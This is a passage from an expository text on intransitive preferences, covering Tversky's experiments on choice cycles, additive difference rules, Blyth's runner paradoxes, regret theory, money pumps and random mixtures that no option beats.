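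Alternatively, she could shortlist everyone within three points of the highest score and hire the most experienced person on the list. With all three candidates, the shortlist is B and C, and she hires B. But if C withdraws, A joins the shortlist and she hires A. Her choice between A and B therefore depends on whether C is a candidate.

### Tversky's gamblers

Amos Tversky, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wanted to test whether an experimenter could reliably make people choose in cycles. He thought earlier studies, including May's, had found no significant violations of transitivity partly because no precise theory had guided which options they offered. He also preferred to repeat a few well-chosen questions many times instead of asking many questions a few times.

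Repetition matters because people do not always make the same choice twice. Tversky therefore tested a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. It requires that a person who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. Occasional slips by someone with a fixed ordering would not violate this condition, but someone whose ordering kept changing could violate it, as the student with shifting attention would have done with May's three spouses.

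He used five gambles, each offering a chance of a prize and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed one gamble, with the prize in figures and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc. A difference of 25 cents was easy to see, but a difference of 1/24 in the black part was not. Tversky predicted that some people would ignore small differences in probability and choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but would choose the better chance when comparing A with E.

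He looked for such people in a preliminary session with 18 Harvard undergraduates. They chose three times between each pair of neighbours and three times between A and E. To qualify, a student had to prefer the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and also prefer E to A. Eight students qualified, compared with about three expected if all 18 had chosen at random.

The eight participants came back once a week for five weeks and chose between the two gambles in each pair 20 times in total. Tversky mixed in choices between five other gambles to keep them from remembering their earlier answers. At the end of each session, they played one of the gambles they had chosen, and its result was their only pay.

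Six of the eight students chose in a cycle. One, for example, chose A over B in 75% of trials, B over C in 85%, C over D in 80% and D over E in 85%, but chose A over E in only 15%. Tversky tested whether each student's answers could have come by chance from someone who satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, and rejected this at the 5% level for five students. All the violations went in the direction he had predicted, which the test did not take into account. He rejected the lexicographic semiorder for only one of the eight.

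Another of the six explained that he took the higher prize when the probabilities were close and the better chance of winning when the probabilities were far apart. When Tversky asked whether this might make his choices intransitive, the student said he did not think so but was not sure. The students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

Tversky argued that selecting the students did not bias the result, since the question was whether any individual violated the condition. He was right, because he tested them on new answers. But the experiment shows only that some people choose this way under conditions designed to encourage it. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* notes that more recent experiments have not conclusively confirmed intransitivity.

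The results also depended on the spacing of the gambles. Tversky gave 36 other students the preliminary test with three sets of gambles. Thirteen met the criterion with the original set. Only six did when he doubled the differences in probability, and eight did when he used smaller prizes that differed by 10 cents. If the students had chosen by tossing a coin, five or six would have met the criterion with each set, so only the original gambles gave a result clearly above chance. This fits a threshold rule, because larger differences in probability are harder to ignore and smaller differences in prizes are less tempting.

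### Choosing students for a college

In his second experiment, Tversky asked 36 undergraduates which of two applicants they would admit to college. A graph showed each applicant's percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. In the instructions, he told the students that intellectual ability would naturally be the most important factor and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable.

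The students first compared all 45 pairs of ten applicants. The more able an applicant was, the lower he scored on the other two characteristics. Fifteen students mostly went by ability when the difference in ability was large and by the other characteristics when it was small. Tversky estimated how large the difference had to be before each of them switched, and divided them into four groups with similar thresholds. For each group he created five new applicants. When the five were ranked by ability, neighbours differed by less than the group's threshold, but the most and least able differed by more.

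About two weeks later, the 15 students compared their five new applicants, judging each pair three times. They chose the less able of two neighbours in 140 of 180 trials, but chose the least able of the five over the most able in only two of 45. When each student's preference in a pair was taken to be the applicant chosen at least twice, 14 of the 15 had at least one cycle. The other student had changed his approach since the first session and now chose the more able applicant every time.

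Five applicants form ten sets of three, of which at most half can be cycles. On average, 30.7% of the sets were cycles. The lexicographic semiorder predicted 30.2%, while the best-fitting choice rates that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity predicted 19.9%. The difference between the observed 30.7% and the predicted 19.9% was statistically significant.

The instructions make this experiment weaker evidence about how people choose without guidance. Tversky had told the students which characteristic mattered most and warned them that its scores were unreliable, which comes close to recommending the rule. But he had not recommended cycles, and none of the students realised that their choices formed one. A few denied it emphatically and asked to see his records. One student said he must have made a mistake, but called the lexicographic semiorder a reasonable way to choose after Tversky explained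 it.

### Adding up the differences

Tversky also looked for a general theory that would show when rules of this kind are transitive. His additive difference rule compares two options on one characteristic at a time, decides how much each difference counts, and adds the results. Suppose a₁ is the value to a person of option A on the first characteristic, b₁ is the value of B on it, and so on for n characteristics. She prefers A to B exactly when

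φ₁(a₁ − b₁) + φ₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + φₙ(aₙ − bₙ) > 0.

Each function φ determines how much a difference counts. An advantage must count as much for an option as a disadvantage of the same size counts against it, so φ(−d) = −φ(d).

The choice of function gives different rules.

| Rule | How much a difference counts |
|---|---|
| Adding points | Its size, multiplied by the weight of the characteristic |
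| Majority rule | 1 for any advantage, −1 for any disadvantage |
| Lexicographic semiorder | 0 up to the threshold; beyond it, more than all the less important characteristics together |

For the employer, an IQ difference of more than three points could count for 2, a smaller one for 0, and any difference in experience for 1. A then beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, because only experience counts in those comparisons. C beats A by 1, because C's advantage in IQ counts for 2 and A's advantage in experience counts for 1.

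### When is the rule transitive?

Tversky assumed that each function is continuous and increasing, so a larger advantage always counts for more. He proved that the answer depends on the number of characteristics.

- With one characteristic, the rule is always transitive.
- With two, it is transitive if and only if φ₁(d) = φ₂(td) for some positive number t.
- With three or more, it is transitive if and only if every function is linear, meaning that φᵢ(d) = tᵢd for some positive number tᵢ.

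If the functions are linear, the rule is equivalent to adding points. Because t(a − b) equals ta − tb, each option has a total of its own, and the person prefers the option with the higher total.

With two characteristics, preferences can be transitive even if the functions are curved, as long as the functions have the same shape. Suppose A differs from B by d₁ on one characteristic and d₂ on the other. The person prefers A when φ₁(d₁) + φ₂(d₂) is positive. If φ₁(d₁) = φ₂(td₁), then φ₂(td₁) must be greater than φ₂(−d₂). Since φ₂ is increasing, td₁ must be greater than −d₂, so td₁ + d₂ must be positive. She therefore chooses as if she were adding points. Bar-Hillel and Margalit's claim that non-linear functions guarantee intransitivity is too strong for two characteristics.

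Functions with different shapes can produce cycles. Tversky describes a man who intends to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, which brings the price to $2,167, and the extra $78 seems negligible. The man then adds a radio for $47, power brakes for $64 and so on, until the car costs $2,593. He may then prefer the simplest car, because the accessories are not worth $504 to him.

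Suppose every accessory costs the same and is worth 1.5 points to him. A price difference of one accessory counts for 1 point against the more expensive car, but a difference of two counts for 4, because large price differences bother him disproportionately. He prefers one accessory to none and two to one, because the extra accessory adds 1.5 points and its price subtracts 1. But he prefers none to two, because two accessories add 3 points and their price subtracts 4.

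With three characteristics, we can prove that the functions must be linear. When two options are equal on one characteristic, the rule for two characteristics applies to the other two, so all three functions must have the same shape. We can then rescale the characteristics so that they share a single function φ. Let d and e be any two positive numbers, and suppose three options have the following values.

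| Option | First characteristic | Second characteristic | Third characteristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | d + e | e | 0 |
| Y | 0 | d + e | e |
| Z | e | 0 | d + e |

X is ahead of Y by d + e on the first characteristic and behind by d and e on the other two. Y differs from Z, and Z from X, by the same amounts, but with the characteristics in a different order. If φ(d + e) is greater than φ(d) + φ(e), the person prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. If it is smaller, her preferences cycle in the opposite direction. To avoid both cycles, φ(d + e) must equal φ(d) + φ(e) for all d and e, and the only increasing functions with this property are linear.

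So a person can get a cycle either by giving extra weight to large differences or by giving them too little. Bar-Hillel and Margalit think that people often give them too little. For example, the difference between salaries of $50,000 and $60,000 may seem smaller than two differences of $5,000 added together. They note that how large a difference seems is usually not a linear function of its physical size.

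Tversky's theorem does not cover majority rule or the lexicographic semiorder, because their functions have flat stretches and sudden jumps, though he calls the lexicographic semiorder a "limiting case" of his rule. The table still gives a cycle for majority rule, because one large difference counts for 1 and two smaller ones count for 2. The theorem guarantees only that a violation of transitivity exists somewhere among all possible options. A person may never meet those options, so the theorem does not imply that cycles are common.

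### Schumm's boxes of ornaments

The employer's cycle might result from her refusal to weigh intelligence against experience. In 1987, the philosopher George Schumm published an example of a cycle that requires no such refusal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, his agent chooses among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The following scores fit his example if the agent notices only differences greater than 1.

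| Box | Red ball | Green ball | Blue ball | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Box 1 has a noticeably more attractive red ball than box 2. Box 1's green and blue balls are each less attractive than box 2's by 0.6, but she cannot see the difference, so she prefers box 1. She prefers box 2 to box 3 because of its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of its blue ball. Her preferences form a cycle, although for each colour separately they form a semiorder and contain no cycle.

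In each comparison, one box is noticeably better in one respect and not noticeably worse in any, which seems an excellent reason for preferring it. She doesn't rank the colours by importance, count them or trade one off against another.

The scores are those of X, Y and Z above, with d and e both 0.6. Each of three rules treats them differently.

| Rule | Box 1 against box 2 | Preferences among the boxes |
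|---|---|---|
| Adding points | 1.2 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 | All three tie |
| Majority rule | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 2 over 1, 1 over 3, 3 over 2 |
| Ignoring differences of up to 1 | 1.2 + 0 + 0 = 1.2 | 1 over 2, 2 over 3, 3 over 1 |

Ignoring small differences was supposed to correct majority rule, but here it gives exactly the opposite cycle.

The agent could avoid the cycle by adding each box's scores before applying her threshold. All three boxes have the same total, so she would be indifferent among them. Whether she should depends on what her threshold means. If she wants attractive ornaments and fails to see some of the differences between them, her preference for box 1 over box 2 is a mistake that better eyesight would correct. If she cares only about the differences she can see, there is nothing for her to add, and it is much harder to say which of her three preferences is wrong.

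Schumm concluded that nobody can plausibly give up transitive indifference and still insist that strict preference is transitive. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, replies that this conclusion is too strong, because Schumm's example requires intransitive indifference on each of three characteristics. Luce's coffee drinker judges coffee on only one scale, and her strict preferences are always transitive.

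Two characteristics are not enough for Schumm's kind of cycle either. Suppose the agent prefers one option to another only when it is noticeably better in one respect and not noticeably worse in the other. If we measure each characteristic in units of its threshold, the preferred option is more than one unit better in one respect and at most one unit worse in the other. It always has the higher total, so her preferences cannot form a cycle. With three characteristics, she can lose up to one unit in each of two respects without noticing, which is enough to cancel the gain in the third.

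Gustafsson's three coffee tickets have the same structure as Schumm's boxes, with the results of a die in place of the colours. They need only one threshold, because every roll involves the same three cups. Mongin objects that a person's preferences may depend on the event that decides what he gets. He imagines a climber who does not know how fit he will be next year. If the climber is very fit, he will find Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso equally dull, and if he is unfit, equally horrendous. He will prefer a higher mountain only if he is fairly fit and the difference in height is large. If three tickets assign the mountains according to his fitness, he strictly prefers one ticket to another in only one of the three comparisons, so there is no cycle. Assigning the mountains by a die instead would not remove his uncertainty about his fitness. The objection has less force against the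 coffee tickets, since the coffee drinker presumably knows how sweet he likes his coffee, and his taste does not depend on how the die lands.

### Shortcuts and their errors

Tversky called transitivity one of the most compelling principles of rational behaviour and repeated the money pump argument for it. But he doubted that his students had been irrational, because a rule that occasionally produces a cycle may still be a good approximation to what a person wants.

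He had several reasons for thinking that people would compare options on one characteristic at a time instead of valuing each option separately. Judging the difference in intelligence between two candidates is easier than judging what a given combination of intelligence and emotional stability is worth. If one option is slightly better in every respect, a direct comparison makes this obvious, while separate valuations might obscure it. A person choosing between two houses can also decide that the differences in style and location roughly cancel out, and then consider only whether the larger house is worth the extra money.

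How people receive information can encourage either method. Tversky suggested that voters are more likely to evaluate politicians separately if each one presents all his views at once, and to compare them issue by issue if they debate one issue at a time. People can also give too much weight to characteristics that are easy to compare. In a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Douglas MacPhillamy, people gave more weight to a characteristic when they had scores on it for both options than when they had a score for only one. Bar-Hillel and Margalit show how this could lead to a cycle among three students competing for a scholarship.

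| Student | English | Maths | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | No grade |
| Y | B | No grade | A |
| Z | No grade | A | B |

Any two students have one subject in common. A judge who gives that subject more weight prefers X to Y because of English, Y to Z because of history, and Z to X because of maths.

If a year of experience is really worth 0.6 of an IQ point to the employer, then A is worth 119.2, B 118.8 and C 120. Her rule approximates these values fairly well. It gets only one comparison wrong, preferring B to C when C is worth just 1.2 points more.

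Going by IQ alone would be even easier and would give her an ordering, so saving effort is not enough to justify the rule. As Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out, the two rules disagree only about candidates with similar scores. With these three candidates, she would also make one mistake going by IQ alone, preferring B to A, which loses 0.4 points. The threshold does better in other cases. Going by IQ alone, she would prefer a candidate with a score of 116 and no experience to A, and lose 3.2 points. So the best defence of the threshold rule is that it uses some information about experience with little extra work.

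The unreliability of the test is a weaker defence. Suppose that the errors in each score have a standard deviation of three points and that the employer knows nothing else about the candidates' intelligence. A candidate who scores three points higher than another still has about a 76% chance of being the more intelligent, so the employer has a reason to give small differences less weight, but not to ignore them.

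The rule can also lead to large mistakes. An employer who follows it would choose someone with an IQ of 119 and no experience over someone with an IQ of 115 and 30 years of experience, even though the second person is 14 points better when each year of experience counts for 0.6 points. The rule is therefore a good approximation only if the most important characteristic is much more important than the others, or if the others do not vary much.

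Tversky's defence is also much stronger for a single choice than for a series, because small mistakes can add up. In any one comparison, the employer gives up at most three IQ points for experience. But if she compares a series of candidates and keeps the winner each time, she can lose three points at every step, just as the car buyer accepts one small increase after another.

Tversky recognised that anyone who uses an approximation assumes that "the world is not designed to take advantage" of it. His own experiments were designed to do so, and sales techniques often are too, such as offering a car's accessories one at a time. He added that people rarely discover their own cycles, because they seldom compare a rejected option with later ones, and it may no longer be available. This explains how a person could keep using such a rule, but it also means she would not learn from her mistakes.

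Baumann goes further than Tversky and uses the non-linearity of such functions to argue that rational preferences need not be transitive. On this view, the function need not approximate anything. If a $4 difference between two meals matters to Fred more than twice as much as a $2 difference, more careful calculation would not reveal a hidden ordering. He therefore cannot defend the rule as a shortcut, and must instead defend the cycle itself against the complaints about money pumps and missing best options.

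### Cycles among well-fed animals

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston showed in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) that an animal can violate transitivity while gaining food at the highest possible rate, because an option may soon disappear or a better one may come back. Natural selection would therefore not necessarily remove the tendency to choose in cycles.

For example, suppose a bird has ten minutes left before dark. Each kind of food takes a certain time to eat and disappears after a certain time unless the bird has started eating it.

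| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Disappears after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 1 minute |
| B | 1 | 2 | 5 minutes |
| C | 3 | 6 | 3 minutes |

If A and B are available, the bird should start with A, because B will still be there four minutes later, but A would be gone if it ate B first. If B and C are available, it should start with B, because C will still be there two minutes later. But if A and C are available, it can eat only one of them, so it should take C. It therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and gets as much energy as possible each time.

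The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives a human parallel. A developer who renovates and sells one house at a time may prefer house B to house A when only those two are available, but do best by buying A when a third is also available, because the houses take different amounts of time to renovate.

These cases offer little support for thresholds or majority rule, because the bird ignores no differences and counts no characteristics. It always prefers the meal with more energy, so its preferences are ordered. The choices look cyclic only to an observer who records which food the bird eats first and overlooks what it can eat afterwards. Eating A when B will still be there is a different option from eating A when C will be gone.

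An older argument is closer to Tversky's defence. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, suggest that some bad decisions are side effects of rules that perform well overall. Selection favours rules according to their effect on reproductive success, so a rule that works well where an animal evolved may do badly in a laboratory. A threshold rule could have survived if small differences were rarely worth the time needed to assess them. This is only a possible explanation. To support it, biologists would have to show that animals that used a threshold did at least as well as those that compared options more carefully.

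## 1972–2020: choosing the likelier winner, and regret

The bird only seemed to choose in cycles, because what it gained from one food depended on which other food was there. The value of a bet on a runner also depends on who else is in the race, because the bet pays only if that runner beats the others.

In 1959 the Polish mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła showed that three independent random quantities can form a cycle in which the first probably exceeds the second, the second probably exceeds the third, and the third probably exceeds the first. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, call this the Steinhaus–Trybuła paradox. A person who follows the likelier-winner rule, preferring one gamble to another if it has more than an even chance of paying more, can therefore have cyclic preferences.

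### Blyth's runners

The statistician Colin Blyth published several examples of such cycles in 1972, including one about three runners. The following times fit his example.

| Runner | Time |
|---|---|
| A | 2 minutes (60% chance) or 5 minutes (40%) |
| B | Always 3 minutes |
| C | 1 minute (40% chance) or 4 minutes (60%) |

A beats B whenever A takes 2 minutes, which has a 60% chance. B beats C whenever C takes 4 minutes, which also has a 60% chance. C beats A if C takes 1 minute (40%) or if C takes 4 minutes and A takes 5 (60% × 40% = 24%), a total chance of 64%.

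Suppose a bettor wins a fixed prize if she names the winner of a race between two of the runners. She should back A against B, B against C, and C against A, because each time she is backing the runner more likely to win her the prize. Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue that any other choices would be flawed, because the cycle is a fact about the runners. The statement "A is a better bet than B" is incomplete unless it specifies the race.

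The results of two-runner races also don't determine who will probably win when all three run together. In another of Blyth's examples, the runners' times depend on each other, and only three finishing orders are possible.

| Chance | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | A | C |
| 40% | C | A | B |

A has a 65% chance of finishing ahead of B and a 60% chance of finishing ahead of C, and B has a 60% chance of finishing ahead of C. Pairwise comparisons therefore rank them A, B, C, with no cycle. But C is the most likely to win the race, and A is the least likely. If the percentages were shares of voters, A would be the Condorcet winner despite having the fewest first-place votes.

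### Three portfolios

The likelier-winner rule is less obviously right when there is no prize for winning. Suppose an investor can choose among three portfolios with these payoffs.

| Portfolio | Payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | $4 million (chance 2/3) or $1 million (1/3) | $3 million |
| B | $3 million for certain | $3 million |
| C | $5 million (chance 1/3) or $2 million (2/3) | $3 million |

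If A and C pay off independently, there are nine equally likely cases, and each ranks the portfolios by what they pay.

| A pays | C pays | Cases out of nine | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $2 million | 4 | A, B, C |
| $4 million | $5 million | 2 | C, A, B |
| $1 million | $2 million | 2 | B, C, A |
| $1 million | $5 million | 1 | C, B, A |

A pays more than B in six cases out of nine, B pays more than C in six, and C pays more than A in five. An investor who follows the likelier-winner rule therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Each of the nine cases corresponds to a voter, and the first three rankings are the ones in Condorcet's example. Butler and Blavatskyy point out that the voting paradox can arise this way when one person compares risky options.

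In the same table, A pays the most of the three portfolios in four cases, C in three and B in two. A is therefore the most likely to pay the most, and an investor choosing from all three at once could reasonably take it, even though C has a better than even chance of paying more than A. In Rabinowicz's terms, this would make the cycle benign.

### How strong and how common these cycles can be

C's advantage over A is smaller than the other two. To see how strong the weakest step of a cycle can be, suppose A pays its higher amount with probability p and C pays its lower amount with the same probability. A then beats B with probability p, and B beats C with probability p. C beats A unless A pays its higher amount and C its lower one, so C's chance is 1 − p². Raising p strengthens the first two steps but weakens the third. The weakest step is strongest when all three are equal, which requires

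p = 1 − p², so p = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

Trybuła in 1961 and Zalman Usiskin in 1964 published proofs that no other three independent gambles do better. So in any cycle of three independent gambles, at least one of the preferred gambles has at most a 61.8% chance of winning.

The limit is higher if the payoffs can depend on each other. In any outcome, at most two of the three steps can hold, because otherwise A's payoff would exceed itself. The three probabilities therefore add to at most 2, and the smallest is at most 2/3. The gambles reach this limit if there are three equally likely outcomes and the order of the payoffs in each matches the ranking of a different one of Condorcet's voters. With four independent gambles the limit is also 2/3, and it approaches 3/4 as the number of independent gambles grows.

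How often a cycle occurs depends on how the gambles are chosen. Suppose there are three independent gambles, each with three equally likely payoffs, and all nine payoffs are different. There are 280 ways to divide the payoffs among the gambles, and five of them produce a cycle. If every division is equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 56, or about 1.8%.

| First gamble | Second | Third | Wins out of nine: first over second, second over third, third over first |
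|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 9 | 1, 7, 8 | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 6 |
| 2, 3, 9 | 1, 6, 8 | 4, 5, 7 | 5, 5, 6 |
| 2, 4, 9 | 1, 7, 8 | 3, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 5 |
| 2, 4, 9 | 1, 6, 8 | 3, 5, 7 | 5, 5, 5 |
| 1, 5, 9 | 3, 4, 8 | 2, 6, 7 | 5, 5, 5 |

The first row has the same structure as the three portfolios. In every row, each gamble's numbers add up to 14, 15 or 16, so when payoffs are evenly spaced, these cycles occur only among gambles with nearly equal averages.

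Cycles are about three times as common if one event with three equally likely results decides all the payoffs. If every ranking is equally likely for each result, cycles occur in 12 of 216 cases, or 1 in 18, the same as for three voters. An investor choosing among real portfolios may face cycles more or less often than either figure, because market payoffs are not assigned at random.

### How regret can produce a cycle

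In 1982 the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed a theory in which people have a reason to compare gambles event by event. As Bar-Hillel and Margalit explain, the theory distinguishes the utility of an outcome that simply happens to a person from its utility when she has chosen it. Someone who wins $100 may regret her choice if the gamble she rejected would have paid $300, and rejoice if it would have paid nothing.

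Suppose gamble A would give a person utility aₛ in event s, before any regret or rejoicing, and gamble B would give her bₛ. If pₛ is the probability of the event, she prefers A to B exactly when

p₁Q(a₁ − b₁) + p₂Q(a₂ − b₂) + … + pₙQ(aₙ − bₙ) > 0.

The function Q combines the difference in utility with the regret and rejoicing it causes, and Q(−d) = −Q(d). This is Tversky's additive difference rule with events in place of characteristics. If Q is linear, regret and rejoicing don't affect her choices, and she prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. By Tversky's theorem, any other continuous and increasing Q gives her intransitive preferences among some gambles with three or more events.

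Bar-Hillel and Margalit give an example with three equally likely events.

| Gamble | First event | Second event | Third event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| B | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| C | $200 | $300 | $100 |

Each gamble offers the same chance of each prize, so someone who cares only about what she wins will be indifferent between them. But suppose she also cares about what she could have won. If she chooses A over B, she will be $200 behind in the first event and $100 ahead in each of the other two. If being $100 ahead in two events matters more to her than being $200 behind in one, she prefers A. B compares with C in the same way, and so does C with A, so her preferences form a cycle.

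If one lead of $200 counts for more than two of $100, all three preferences reverse, so the cycle runs the other way. Loomes and Sugden favoured this second assumption, that large regrets weigh disproportionately, because it predicted several known departures from the standard theory of choice between gambles. The likelier-winner rule is an extreme case of the first assumption, because it counts leads of every size equally.

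Peter Fishburn developed a more general theory in the same year. He used a function of two options, φ(A, B), instead of giving each option its own utility. The function is positive when the person prefers A to B and negative when she prefers B to A. Swapping the options changes only the sign, so φ(B, A) = −φ(A, B). The theory does not require φ(C, A) to be negative when φ(A, B) and φ(B, C) are positive.

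For the three gambles above, we can apply φ in each event and add the results. A is preferred to B if φ($100, $300) + φ($200, $100) + φ($300, $200) is positive, and the comparisons of B with C and of C with A contain the same three terms in a different order. When gambles pay off independently, Fishburn's theory instead averages φ over every combination of payoffs:

φ(A, B) = the sum of P(A pays x) × P(B pays y) × φ(x, y) over all x and y.

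Brandl and Brandt note that in that case it coincides with regret theory. If the three gambles were independent, the person would be indifferent between them, because all three offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.

The portfolios are independent, but they can still form a cycle because their probabilities differ. Whether they do depends on how much weight a lead of d million dollars carries.

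| A lead of $d million counts for | φ(A, B) | φ(B, C) | φ(C, A) | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| √d | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | The same cycle |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | All three tie |
| d² | −0.67 | −0.67 | 0.44 | C over B, B over A, C over A |

The first row shows the likelier-winner rule. In the last row, large leads get disproportionate weight, as Loomes and Sugden assumed, and the investor's preferences form an ordering. So regret theory allows cycles but doesn't make them inevitable.

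The likelier-winner rule itself cannot produce a cycle among independent gambles with only three possible payoffs. For each gamble, divide the chance of avoiding the lowest payoff by the chance of missing the highest. The gamble with the higher result is always the likelier winner, so the rule gives an ordering. (A gamble that is certain to pay the highest amount comes first.)

Four payoffs are enough for a cycle. An example from Brandl and Brandt works with prizes of $300, $200, $100 and nothing. The first gamble pays $100 for certain. The second pays $300 with a 40% chance and otherwise nothing, so the first beats it 60% of the time. The third pays $200 with a 60% chance and otherwise nothing, so it beats the first 60% of the time. The second beats the third 40% of the time and loses 36% of the time, and both pay nothing in the remaining 24%. Because of these ties, the rule has to compare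 the chance of winning with the chance of losing.

Regret is easy to confuse with a threshold. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe a person who compares three pieces of good news:

- The day after she bought 800 shares, they rose by a dollar each, and she gained $800.
- A portfolio she had not touched for months gained $900 overnight.
- The day after she sold 1,000 of her 2,000 shares, they rose by a dollar each, and she gained $1,000.

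She may prefer the first to the second because she is pleased with her purchase, and the second to the third because she regrets the sale. But she may prefer the third to the first because of the extra $200. Regret alone does not explain this cycle. Her pleasure at the purchase is worth more than $100 to her, and avoiding regret about the sale is worth more than another $100, so together they should outweigh $200. Her preferences form a cycle only because the feelings count for less when the difference in money is large. Bar-Hillel and Margalit compare her rule to a lexicographic semiorder.

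### Trading with the bettor and the investor

A money pump is hard to build against someone who bets on races. Suppose A has a 55% chance of beating B, B has a 60% chance of beating C, and C has a 65% chance of beating A. A bettor who has backed A against B will refuse a trader's offer to exchange her bet for one on C, because C is not in that race.

The trader might be able to replace B with C in the race and let her back C instead. This would raise her chance of winning from 55% to 65%, so she would pay a little for it. But she would then have the best bet available and would refuse every later offer. She would pay at most twice, if the trader first offered her the race between B and C. However, whoever arranges the races can still favour a particular runner by choosing the opponent.

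The investor is easier to exploit, because all three portfolios can be on sale at once. Suppose he has B and pays a small fee to exchange it for A, which will probably return more. If he compares only the portfolio he has with the one on offer, he will, like the professor, go on to pay for C and then pay again to get B back.

But the rule presumably appealed to him because he would hate to learn that a portfolio he rejected had done better. If so, he has no reason to forget B once he has given it up. When the trader offers him C for A, he should consider all three portfolios, and A is the most likely to pay the most. He therefore keeps A and has paid one fee.

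If he had started with A, he might have paid to exchange it for C before he knew that B was available. Once B was offered, he would refuse it, because it is the least likely of the three to pay the most, but he might pay a second fee to get A back. He would then stop trading, because A is the most likely to pay the most. He would have lost two fees and gained nothing, but the trader could not repeat the exchanges. He might even refuse to buy A back, because A minus two fees is certain to pay less than the A he could have kept.

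So Bar-Hillel and Margalit go too far in claiming that nobody can exploit people whose options are comparative in this way. Their argument holds for the races, which only the organiser can change, but it holds for the investor only if he keeps the rejected portfolios in mind. If he judges every choice by comparing two options, Gustafsson's single-payment money pump works on him, as it did on the professor.

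### A random choice that nothing beats

Each portfolio loses to one of the others, so if the investor chooses first, a rival can always pick one with at least a 5/9 chance of paying more. He can remove this advantage by choosing at random. Suppose he draws lots, with a 3/7 chance of getting A, 1/7 of getting B and 3/7 of getting C.

| Rival has | Investor is ahead | Rival is ahead | Both have the same portfolio |
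|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 |
| C | 2/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 |

For example, suppose the rival has B. The investor has a 3/7 chance of drawing A, which beats B two times out of three, so this adds 2/7 to his chance of being ahead. He also has a 3/7 chance of drawing C, which beats B one time out of three, so this adds 1/7. His total chance of being ahead is 3/7, and the same calculation gives the rival 3/7.

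The weights come from the margins of victory, meaning the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. A beats B by 1/3, B beats C by 1/3, and C beats A by 1/9. Each portfolio's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 1/3 to 1/9 to 1/3, or 3 to 1 to 3. Suppose the rival has A. The investor's disadvantage from drawing B is B's weight times its margin of defeat, 1/9 × 1/3. His advantage from drawing C is C's weight times its margin of victory, 1/3 × 1/9, so the two cancel. The same method works for any cycle of three options.

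With more options the weights are harder to find, but they always exist. Suppose two players each choose an option and the one with the better option wins. The rules treat the players alike, so neither can have an advantage if both play as well as possible. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some random choice guarantees each player at least an even result, whatever the other does. Fishburn noted that this applies to any preferences over a finite set of options that fit his function φ, including preferences with cycles. So if random choices are allowed, a person with a cycle has a choice that no other available choice beats, contrary to the usual complaint that such a person has no best option.

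Sometimes people can mix the options themselves, without drawing lots. Brandl and Brandt imagine 100 delegates choosing among four proposals for a nation's budget.

| Delegates | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25 | A, B, C, D |
| 20 | B, A, C, D |
| 45 | C, A, D, B |
| 10 | D, B, C, A |

Majorities prefer A to B by 40 votes, B to C by 10, and C to A by 10. If the delegates may combine the proposals, the method gives weights of 1/6 to A, 1/6 to B and 2/3 to C, and no proposal or combination of proposals beats this compromise. Proposal A would spend 40% of the budget on education, B 30% and C 20%, so the compromise spends 25%. But the method assumes that the delegates judge combinations much as they would judge lotteries, which ignores the possibility that each extra sum spent on a department does less good than the last.

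Brandl and Brandt argue that a person who picks the best mixture would not want to exchange it for anything else. This is true of the delegates, who can keep a divided budget, but it is less clear for the investor once he has drawn his lot. If he draws A, he would rather have C, and the trader can still offer it to him. He will avoid trading around the cycle only if he treats the draw as final, which is the resolute choice that McClennen defended and Gustafsson questioned.

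### Pratt's objection

Blyth thought his examples counted against axioms such as transitivity. In a comment published with his article, the statistician John Pratt argued instead that if a rule for choosing conflicts with transitivity, we should reject the rule. In his view, Blyth had only exposed the weaknesses of "superficially plausible preference criteria".

Pratt's view is convincing when a person cares about the payoffs themselves. The likelier-winner rule would have an investor trade a certain $3 million for a gamble with a 2/3 chance of paying one dollar more and a 1/3 chance of paying nothing. Majority rule also ignored the size of differences when it counted 0.08 seconds of speed as much as a large difference in accuracy. Few people would follow either rule once they noticed this.

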